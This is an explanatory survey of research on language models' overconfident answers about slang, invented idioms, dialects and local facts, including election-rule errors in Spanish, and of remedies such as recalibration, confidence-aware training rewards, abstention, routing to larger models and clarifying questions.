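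These answers are partly defensible. Engadget called the badger explanation a logical attempt, and most people would probably guess something similar if a friend used the phrase. GPT-4o showed the same skill in tests when it interpreted newly invented idioms. The mistake was to present the phrase as an established saying. An answer beginning "I can't find this saying, but it might mean" would have been fine.

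This defence doesn't cover invented origins. In the blog post *Hallucinated proverbs*, the linguist Zwicky (2025) reports that a reader asked Google about the origin of "You can't get a song out of Mitzi". Google first answered that the saying came from the name Mitzi and its supposed link with bitterness. When the reader tried again, Google answered that it was a common idiom with no specific origin.

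Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) reports that the results page included a note that Google had found no results for the exact phrase. The note was a useful clue, but it appeared outside the explanation. The page also had the warning label "Generative AI is experimental", which can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones because it appears on both.

Google replied that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available. It also told Android Authority that it had changed the system to show fewer overviews for "data voids", topics with little information online. But Google (2024) had announced a similar improvement a year earlier, after an overview used a satirical article to answer a question about how many rocks to eat. That update included better detection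 of nonsensical searches but evidently missed many invented proverbs.

Zwicky ran two searches within days of Google's statement. "Mama doesn't do the frug" produced only information about a dance called the frug. "A loose dog won't surf", an example from the press coverage, produced an answer that described the phrase as both an idiom for something unlikely and a statement with no real meaning. Two searches are too few to show whether the change worked.

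### Why viral examples give no error rate

The badger example shows that the product could fail in this way, but not how often it did. People share the funny failures, and nobody counts the searches that returned nothing odd. Straight Arrow News notes that some random phrases did not trigger a false explanation. Many of the people searching were trying to fool the system. Some screenshots may also be fake, since Google complained in 2024 that a very large number of those in circulation were.

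To estimate a rate, researchers would need a fixed list of invented sayings and several searches for each one, because the same search can return different answers. They would also need to include rare but real sayings, which the test of fake Persian idioms lacked.

To measure accuracy on ordinary factual questions, the *New York Times* asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to run the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA through Google. According to the article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

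The 91% covers only the overviews that Oumi could collect and assess, and a language model did most of the grading. SimpleQA doesn't test slang, so the figure is little evidence of how often Google misexplains a regional expression. Oumi's findings on links are more relevant. Only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited, so a user who opened the links to check an answer often couldn't confirm all of it.

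### Election questions in English and Spanish

US election rules are a good test of local knowledge because they differ between states and often change. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in both English and Spanish. They collected the 2,400 answers in June 2026 with web search switched on.

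For each state, 15 of the questions were ones voters might ask, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?" The researchers compiled reference answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible problems in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts did the final grading.

| Grade | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Correct at the core, but incomplete, ambiguous or hedged | 16% | about 27% |
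| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

All six models did worse in Spanish. The share of answers that were accurate and complete fell least for GPT-5.5, from 89% to 82%, while for Meta's Muse Spark it fell from 61% to 38%. About two-thirds of the overall decline came from answers that were basically right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot.

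The other five questions for each state contained false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines. The language made little difference on these questions. The models rejected the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, probably because news media and fact-checkers have covered many of them at length.

De la Fuente and colleagues describe recurring "false certainty", in which models gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed. In Arizona, for instance, voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026 to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline of five business days, which falls two days after the current one.

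These examples are convincing, but the study didn't measure how certain the answers sounded. Its middle grade covers both hedged and incomplete answers, so an answer with a warning to check the rules could get the same grade as one that omitted a rule without any warning. The table therefore shows that Spanish speakers got worse answers, but not whether those answers sounded more or less sure.

The reason for the language gap isn't clear. The same law applies whichever language the voter uses, and the report attributes the gap mainly to omissions rather than missing knowledge. In a later summary of press coverage, ISD mentions a shortage of Spanish sources as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that the models search less often in Spanish. When answers to ordinary voter questions cited no sources, they were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in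 Spanish. On the questions with misleading claims, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of the English ones.

The percentages may not be typical of the whole country, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes. They asked each model each question only once in each language. They tested five of the six models through developer APIs instead of the apps that voters use, which may have different safeguards.

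### Do people believe strongly worded answers?

A confident wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines how often strongly worded answers are wrong and how often people rely on such wording.

GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered 7,494 MMLU exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The questions were parallel translations, so the study tests the effect of language, not local knowledge. Each prompt included ten worked examples, five with a phrase of certainty such as "It's definitely" and five with a phrase of doubt such as "It might be". The models were therefore imitating a format that required such phrases, which they seldom use unprompted.

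Three native or advanced speakers of each language rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, from 1 to 7. Ratings of 6 and 7 counted as strong, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 1 and 2 as weak, and the majority decided each phrase's label. The raters agreed only moderately, with scores from 0.26 for Mandarin to 0.45 for English on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the Llama models, the researchers trained classifiers to reproduce the raters' labels, which they did about 78% of the time.

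The first figure in each cell of the table below is the model's error rate on the whole test, calculated from its published accuracy. The second is its error rate on answers where it used strong wording.

| Language | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% / 11% | 33% / 36% | 41% / 38% |
| French | 24% / 16% | 42% / 43% | 63% / 63% |
| German | 22% / 15% | 66% / 66% | 77% / 77% |
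| Japanese | 23% / 15% | 54% / 53% | 69% / 70% |
| Mandarin | 24% / 18% | 44% / not given | 58% / not given |

GPT-4o's answers with phrases expressing near-certainty were wrong less often than its answers in general, but 15% of them were still wrong across the five languages. For the Llama models, such phrases were almost no guide to whether an answer was right. Llama 3.1 8B's answers in German with "I am certain" were wrong 77% of the time, the same as its error rate on the whole test.

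Across all languages, the paper reports that 39% of the larger Llama model's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 49% of the smaller model's. The larger model's error rate in German was much higher than its overall rate, at 66%. The overall rates can't be simple averages of the five languages, because the larger model's average would be 39.6% even if its unpublished Mandarin rate were zero. They presumably pool all the answers, so languages in which a model gave more strongly worded answers count for more.

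Some comparisons between languages are unreliable because the researchers dropped every answer that didn't follow the required format. GPT-4o followed it for 89% of French questions but only 29% of English and 23% of Mandarin ones. Its figures of 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin are therefore based on a minority of its answers, which may not be typical.

The share of a model's answers that are confident and wrong also depends on how often it uses strong wording. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its usable answers in English and 80% in Mandarin. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives the proportion of answers that were both strongly worded and wrong, which was about 5% in English and 14% in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% of its answers had weak wording, which matches a documented tendency of Japanese speakers to hedge more.

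### Reliance in four languages

To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak phrases in it. Participants answered 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?" For each question, they saw only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to use the model's answer or look it up later.

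The researchers estimated how often someone who sees a strongly worded answer will rely on a wrong one. They multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that people relied on by the share that were wrong.

| Language | Relied on strong wording | Relied on and wrong, GPT-4o | Relied on and wrong, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 7% | 25% |
| French | 55% | 9% | 34% |
| German | 62% | 10% | 48% |
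| Japanese | 79% | 12% | 55% |

The same people relied more on answers in Japanese than in English at every level of expressed certainty, even when the wording was weak. The extra hedging in Japanese therefore protected them less than an English speaker might expect. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's hedges by testing them on English speakers could get them wrong for Japanese speakers.

The word "overrely" in the paper's title fits some of these results better than others. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in the four languages were right 84–89% of the time, and people relied on strong wording 55–79% of the time. That isn't obviously too much if looking up a capital is a nuisance and a mistake has no consequences. Relying on Llama 3.1 8B's German answers 62% of the time would be too much, but the participants weren't judging that model's record. The calculation combines their reactions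 to geography questions with error rates from a different set of questions.

The participants also never saw the answers, so they couldn't reject one for looking implausible. This is unrealistic for someone who knows a little about the subject, but much closer to the situation of someone asking about a slang word for the first time, who can judge the answer only by its tone.

In ordinary chats, language models usually answer in a neutral tone. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements, which express neither certainty nor doubt, even more than on strongly worded ones. Most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected were also plain statements. Removing words like "definitely" would therefore do little to stop people from believing wrong answers.

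### Learning slang with help from AI

In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Rudinger, Ki and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people use AI to learn real slang. Their 234 participants were fluent in English but had Spanish, German or Chinese as their first language. Each learned eight recent expressions from social media posts, including "delulu", "crash out" and "reheat nachos".

The participants were randomly split into five groups. One group saw only the posts. GPT-4.1 gave a second group a short definition, a third a rewrite of the post in simpler English, and a fourth an explanation of the expression's meaning, tone and typical use. The last group got the expression's entry from the Merriam-Webster dictionary.

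Participants then used each expression in a message to Jo, an imaginary friend who is a native English speaker. Two native speakers rated every message from 1 to 10 for how well formed it was, how well the expression suited the context, and how easy it was to understand. They also rated whether the writer seemed to know what the expression meant.

| Help | Native speakers' ratings, compared with no help | Participants' confidence, compared with no help |
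|---|---|---|
| AI definition | No clear improvement | No clear increase |
| AI rewrite | No clear improvement | Higher |
| AI explanation | Better on every measure | Higher |
| Dictionary entry | Better on context and apparent knowledge of the meaning | Higher |

The rewrite is the worrying case because it made people more confident without reliably improving their messages. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that the simpler English made the task feel easier. Someone can get the gist of a sentence from a rewritten post without learning how to use the expression in another.

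The researchers conclude that learners tend to overestimate how well they are doing. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, while native speakers rated the messages from 1 to 10. Nobody knows how the two scales correspond, so the data can't provide a calibration score, and the conclusion is based on comparing the conditions instead. The study found "no clear improvement", but it could have missed a small benefit.

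To "reheat nachos" means to produce a lesser version of earlier work, such as a song or an album. GPT-4.1 defined it only in the literal sense of warming up food. One participant who received this definition repeated the error in a message to Jo about a late pizza that seemed to have been through the oven twice, complaining that the restaurant had "pulled a reheated nachos on me". The native speakers gave the message between 1 and 1.5 out of 10.

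No form of help clearly made participants better at judging other people's usage. They rated two sample messages for each expression, and their ratings differed from those of native speakers by an average of 2.2 points. The typical gap between a good sample and a poor one was only 3.7 points. One participant found AI help useful for half-familiar words but said of an entirely new one, "I cannot judge whether it is correct".

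The experiment measured the learners' confidence, not the model's. It also used fixed texts, so participants couldn't ask GPT-4.1 follow-up questions or search for more examples, as they might at home.

### Who can catch the error

The people who posted the badger example knew the phrase was invented, so they knew the explanation was wrong. People who ask about real slang usually don't know what it means, so they are less likely to notice a wrong explanation. Wrong explanations of real slang are therefore less likely to go viral than explanations of nonsense, although they may do more harm.

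Being a native speaker isn't always enough to know an expression or use it well. Rudinger and colleagues gave their native-speaking raters the dictionary entries, and messages that native speakers wrote themselves averaged only 7.7 out of 10 for suiting the context. Zwicky gives an example from the comic strip *Zits*, in which a teenager tries to get people to accept "had the radish", an idiom he has made up. The proverb scholar Wolfgang Mieder recognized it as a real expression that some people in Vermont use for something that is done for.

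This also complicates Google's approach to data voids. A real expression from a small community may have almost as little written about it as a made-up one. If the system explains neither, it avoids inventing a meaning but doesn't help a newcomer to Vermont understand the real one.

Outsiders can check some answers. Anyone who opened the link for "milk the thunder" would have found that the phrase wasn't there, and repeating the question about Mitzi exposed two incompatible origins. Omissions are harder to notice. Utah asks voters for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about the number, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. The requirement also came up in nine answers to broader questions about voting by mail, but only four of those mentioned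 the fallback. A voter who didn't already know about the fallback would have had no reason to ask about it after reading one of the other five.

In some products, the person who could spot a mistake doesn't check the text. An Ada Lovelace Institute report on AI transcription in social work recorded errors, especially with accent and dialect, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a British organization that advises on social care. Social workers have to approve the text, but some skim it in minutes under time pressure. Clients know what they said, but they could spot an error only if someone showed them the transcript.

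## Trials of remedies

Because users often can't spot these errors, researchers have tried many ways to make models avoid them or warn users about them. Most trials used general questions or standard languages, so the results may not carry over to dialect, slang or local knowledge.

### Recalibrating each group

In the earlier example, a model answers 100 dialect questions with a confidence of 0.80 and gets 62 right. Reporting 0.62 instead for every dialect question removes the average gap, but AUROC within the dialect stays at 0.50 because all 100 answers still have the same score. AUROC would also stay the same if the original scores varied and the correction lowered them without changing their order.

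If the 900 standard questions also get their correct score of 0.82, AUROC on the whole test rises from 0.50 to 0.56, because the standard answers rank above the dialect ones. This does not help dialect speakers compare answers to their own questions.

Someone also has to mark a sample of dialect answers to find out that 62% are right. With 100 marked answers, the standard error of that estimate is

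√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 0.049

or about 5 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 52% to 72%. With 500, the range narrows to 58–66%.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tried this on languages. They tested 25 open-weight decision models, the same type of system as Jev, in English and 13 other languages. On the same questions, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. They then used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw score z for each option by a number T before converting the scores into probabilities:

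p(option k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 evens out the probabilities and so lowers confidence. The model's choice stays the same.

| Labelled questions used to set T | Average ECE outside English |
|---|---|
| None (T = 1) | 0.041 |
| 500 in English | 0.038 |
| 50 in the language itself | 0.041 |
| 100 in the language itself | 0.035 |
| 200 in the language itself | 0.032 |
| 500 in the language itself | 0.029 |

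Recalibrating with fifty labelled questions did not help on average. The temperature set on English questions overcorrected, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident in the other languages. Recalibration can also make calibration worse. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, the average expected calibration error rose from 0.048 to 0.089 even with 500 questions in the right language.

A model's ECE may fall sharply while its confidence scores remain nearly useless for picking out errors. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested Jais, a small model adapted for Arabic, on medical exam questions. It got 31% of the Arabic questions right, compared with 24% for guessing. Temperature scaling cut its ECE on them from 0.31 to 0.04, but gave 98% of its answers a confidence close to 0.3. AUROC stayed at 0.58 because Mariya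 measured it from the gap between the top two raw scores, and temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number, which keeps them in the same order. The new scores correctly show that Jais is unreliable on medical questions in Arabic, but give little indication of which answers to reject.

Some methods do change the order, such as the averaging over layers that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tried on Llama.

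### Knowing which group a question belongs to

Recalibration by dialect works only if the system can recognize the dialect. Suppose a detector flags 70 of the 100 dialect questions and mistakenly flags 90 of the 900 standard ones. If the model is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged questions within each variety, it answers 73% of the flagged questions correctly. A confidence of 0.73 is then correct for the flagged questions as a whole but 11 points too high for the dialect questions among them. The 30 dialect questions the detector missed would get a confidence of 0.81, which is 19 points too high.

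Dialects can also overlap. In *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026), one classifier labelled 149 of 200 sentences from Beirut as Lebanese and 165 as Syrian. Many sentences got both labels, which is reasonable if people in both countries would say them. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) explains that recalibrating each group separately is enough only when groups don't overlap, and that overlapping groups need multicalibration.

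Grouping questions by subject avoids having to identify the speaker. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a method that recalibrates a model's confidence separately for each subgroup. It brought confidence closer to accuracy than a single overall correction did, including when the researchers compared more and less popular subjects. Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing local knowledge, since many local subjects are obscure elsewhere, though not all obscure subjects are local.

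A method that needs no labelled dialect answers would be more practical. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations in one language and used it to estimate confidence in others. The classifier worked worst in the most distant language, which is encouraging for dialects because they are close to their standard variety. However, its calibration carried over best when the model was about equally accurate in both languages, so a classifier trained on the standard variety might still be overconfident in a dialect where the model is less accurate.

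### Asking for confidence separately from the answer

Models may state more sensible confidence if they don't have to answer at the same time. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested this with a method called Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly. They asked for the answers in a separate prompt.

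The questions were multiple-choice and covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The table compares the method with two others. In one, the model answers a question and states its confidence in the same reply. In the other, it answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right.

| Model | Average ECE (0–100), one answer with confidence | Ten answers, then an estimate | Estimate without answers |
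|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |

(The paper's column of averages swaps GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, so these figures come from its results for each subject.)

Both methods that use batches of ten ask for one estimate per batch, so batching alone can't explain why separating the two tasks helped. The improvement was largest on hard questions, such as expert chemistry, where GPT-4o's ECE fell from 48.5 to 16.1. On easy questions, the method could worsen calibration by making models underconfident, as in college biology, where Llama's ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1.

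Xu and colleagues also tested 100 questions from SimpleQA, whose obscure facts are a little more like local knowledge. With the usual method, GPT-4o's average confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 31%. With the new method, its average confidence was 25% and its accuracy was 36%. The published ECE of 6 for the new method can't be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between average confidence and accuracy. Even so, the model went from extreme overconfidence to moderate underconfidence.

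None of these questions involved dialect, slang or local culture. Kale found the opposite with local questions from Marathi news, where both models he tested were better calibrated when they stated their confidence after answering. The studies differ in models, questions and procedure, so it isn't clear why they disagree.

The method also gives only one estimate for a batch of ten questions. If the estimate is six correct answers, a user still doesn't know which four to doubt. Someone asking about a single slang term has no batch, and the smallest batch that Xu and colleagues tried was five questions.

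### Rewarding calibrated confidence in training

Developers could instead train models to state accurate confidence. Much of today's training for reasoning models rewards a right answer with 1 point and a wrong one with 0, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for bad confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

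p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is right, p, and the reward is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. With p = 0.62, the average reward is 0.352 for a stated confidence of 0.80 and 0.384 for one of 0.62.

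The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 general-knowledge questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed the relevant paragraphs from some of the questions. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets on subjects such as mathematics, science and trivia. Each cell shows the result on similar questions first, then the average for the other sets.

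| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy. Unlike recalibration, it also improved AUROC, and the improvement carried over to the other question sets. Calibration carried over less well, with an ECE of 0.03 on the familiar kind of question and 0.21 on the other sets. If the same were true of dialect questions, a developer could use this training to get a useful ranking of answers and then recalibrate the scores by dialect. Damani and colleagues tested one small model and no dialects, so this combination is only a suggestion.

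The method has known weaknesses. Right and wrong answers given with a confidence of 0 earn the same reward, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) warns that this can make learning unstable. It proposes a reward that is always higher for right answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. A model that assigns 95% confidence to nearly every answer therefore gets few chances to learn that 60% would earn more. Newer rewards target ranking directly. One of those compared in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones according to where their confidence ranks among several answers.

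### Training in some languages can affect others

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests by training it on examples, can make it overconfident in languages that the examples don't include. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on exam questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which wasn't in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

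Label smoothing reduced the models' expected calibration error (ECE) after tuning. Normally, training pushes the model to give the next token in an example a probability of 1. With smoothing, the target is slightly lower, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other tokens. Tuning without smoothing raised Gemma 2 2B's average ECE across 42 languages from 0.05 to 0.32. With smoothing, it was 0.04, and accuracy was almost the same (37.0% and 37.2%). For Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on the same examples, smoothing made a smaller difference, lowering ECE from 0.07 to 0.03.

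In training runs by Du and colleagues, models were more overconfident in other languages than in English, and label smoothing slightly widened that gap, from 1.1 points to 1.8. This doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues, who measured calibration in each language and not the difference from English. Smoothing could lower confidence in every language but lower it most in English. A developer should therefore check both a dialect's own calibration and its gap from the standard variety.

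### What abstention costs

A system can decline to answer whenever its confidence is below a threshold, but it then withholds right answers too. When Qwen2.5 7B answered only the 20% of Mariya's English medical questions it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%, but its right answers also fell from 56 to 18 per 100 questions asked.

To reach the same accuracy, a model may have to have more of its answers rejected in some languages than in others. For each of their models, Du and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. At the same threshold in Tamil, only 90% were right, which is twice the error rate. Reaching 95% in Tamil required a stricter threshold, which accepted 60% of the answers, compared with 86% in English.

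The models were right about 88% of the time in English and 8 points less often in Tamil, so about 80 of every 100 Tamil answers were right. The system accepts 60 of those 100 answers, and 57 of the 60 are right. By this rough estimate, it withholds about 23 right answers from Tamil speakers to avoid giving them about 17 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

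Setting a threshold takes few labelled questions. With 50 in each language, 93.7% of the accepted answers were right on average, compared with 94.7% with 200. These are averages for whole languages, and the study included no dialects.

Developers can also train models to say "I don't know". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a common method, which is to find questions that a model gets wrong and train it to decline them. This training may not work for every kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on real associations with the subject from those that don't. After training on 1,000 examples without such associations, a Llama model declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those where its false answer drew on real associations. Training on examples with real associations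 hardly helped, since the model then declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Refusal training may also fail on slang like "bear". A wrong answer about the animal draws on a lot of real knowledge, so it resembles the kind of error that the training missed. This is only an analogy, because the experiment didn't test slang.

A model can also abstain when its answers in different languages disagree. *MKA* (Duwal, 2025) reports accuracy improvements of 71.2% for Bengali and 15.5% for English over a baseline without this step. The method is less promising for slang, because a model that misreads "bear" will probably translate the wrong sense into every language, so its answers will agree.

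Abstention scores also need careful interpretation. *CausalAbstain* (2025) uses a common measure that counts a decision as correct if the model either answers correctly or declines a question it would have got wrong. A model that can answer only 30% of the questions about a culture would therefore score 70% by declining all of them.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) proposes making uncertain claims less specific, so that a model doesn't always have to choose between a precise answer and none. A model unsure what a "bear bar" is could say that it is a bar for a particular community. This would be useful to someone who has never heard the term, though the model would still need to suspect that "bear" didn't have its everyday meaning.

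### Sending doubtful questions to a stronger model

Many companies use a small, cheap model first and pass difficult questions to a larger one. This could help with unfamiliar language if the small model were less confident on the questions that the larger model could get right. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, pairing small and larger versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. The larger versions had only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

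The small model's confidence on each question was the difference between its top two answer probabilities, and the half of the questions with the lowest confidence went to the larger model. The AUC in the table is the chance that the small model is less confident on a question where the larger model would correct an error than on one where it wouldn't.

| Task | AUC | Accuracy gained over sending a random half |
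|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| Identifying a text's topic | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

On the knowledge test, the small models' confidence was barely better than chance at finding errors that the larger models could correct. The small models got 63–86% of the questions wrong even in the fifth where they were most confident. The larger models got only 24–29% of answers right, but they did correct some of the small models' errors. Perfect selection would have produced an accuracy of 33–36%, while selection by confidence produced 20–25%. Recalling local knowledge is probably more like this test than like identifying a text's topic, although the test's questions were about academic subjects.

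Using one ranking for all four languages gave them unequal access to the larger model. The gap between the languages with the most and least access ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points. On average, the system sent 44% of English questions to the larger model, compared with 51–53% of questions in the other languages. English still had the highest accuracy, so this difference isn't clearly unfair.

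Equal quotas for each language removed the gap in access. The difference in overall accuracy was too small to detect in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and less than 1 point in the other two. Quotas raised average accuracy in English by 1.4 points and lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the other languages.

A dialect could end up in the same position as English here. If dialect questions look familiar to a small model, it may stay confident even if it gets many of them wrong, and the system may rarely send them on. A quota would prevent that, but only if the system could identify the dialect.

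The larger model might lack the same local facts. Looking them up is an alternative, though web search helped little in the trial by Chen and colleagues.

### Asking the user

A clarifying question could prevent errors that a confidence score would miss. If someone asks what "bear" means, the model could ask where they saw the word. If someone asks about the drinking age, it could ask which country they mean.

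Supplying context greatly improved models' answers in Denitto and Savoldi's test of queer slang and in Branco and colleagues' test on Portugal. But in both tests the researchers provided the context without waiting for the model to ask, so the results show how much a good answer to a clarifying question could help, but not whether models would ask one.

Telling a model which dialect a question is in may not help. *DialectalArabicMMLU* reports that when researchers told 14 models which Arabic dialect an exam question was in, average accuracy fell in every dialect. Most models lost less than 4 points, but Gemma 3 12B lost 16 on Syrian questions. It may therefore be better to ask users which country they mean than which dialect they are using.

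A model also has to use what it learns. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* reports that models fell short even when prompted to adapt their answers to the user's cultural background.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) describes a method that doesn't involve asking the user for more information. The model is instructed to look for ambiguity and rewrite an ambiguous question in at least two clearer ways, each with a single answer. A chatbot could use this method to give two definitions of "bear", but only if it identified the slang sense.

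*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) removes the country from questions such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in Algeria?" and trains models to answer more consistently across languages. This makes sense when the language of a question shouldn't affect the answer. But a question about snacks that names no country has no single right answer, so a consistent reply could still be wrong for most people who ask.

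No model in these experiments asked a real user a clarifying question. A direct test would need to count unnecessary questions as well as errors prevented, because a chatbot that asked about every common word would be tiresome. It would also need to use questions that people can answer. Someone who has just come across a slang term can usually say where they saw it, but not which of its meanings the writer intended.

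### Adding data from the community

More training text in a dialect or about a local culture should make a model more accurate. It won't necessarily improve calibration, because confidence may rise along with accuracy.

The training runs by Du and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a Qwen3.8-based decision model on 24,000 English examples, and its accuracy was 19.6 points lower in Tamil than in English. Replacing 2,000 of the examples with Tamil ones reduced the gap to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. But with 2,000 Tamil examples, the growth in overconfidence outside English was 0.8 points, compared with 0.9 without them, and ECE stayed at 0.09. Both measures are averages over 13 languages, so they could hide an improvement in Tamil.

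Extra Tamil data did not help a model based on Gemma 4, which was already only 4.6 points less accurate in Tamil. Before any of this training, the Tamil deficit was 3.9 points for Gemma 4 and 21.4 for Qwen3.8. A developer serving Tamil speakers would therefore have gained more by starting from Gemma 4 than by adding Tamil examples to Qwen3.8.

The Tamil examples came from public datasets for standard tasks, such as identifying a text's topic. Data that a community makes about its own culture could have different effects. For *CARE* (2025), native speakers who had lived in a culture for more than five years selected questions about it and flagged those whose answers change over time. Such labels could in principle teach a model when to hedge, which additional ordinary text might not.

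Community-made material also matters for testing remedies. Du and colleagues gave models the same questions translated by people and by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. On a Tamil reading test, accuracy was 83.5% on the human translation, with average overconfidence of 3.9 points, and 92.6% on the machine translation, with average overconfidence of 0.6 points. A developer who checked a remedy only on machine-translated Tamil could conclude that overconfidence was nearly gone when much of it remained on text written by people.
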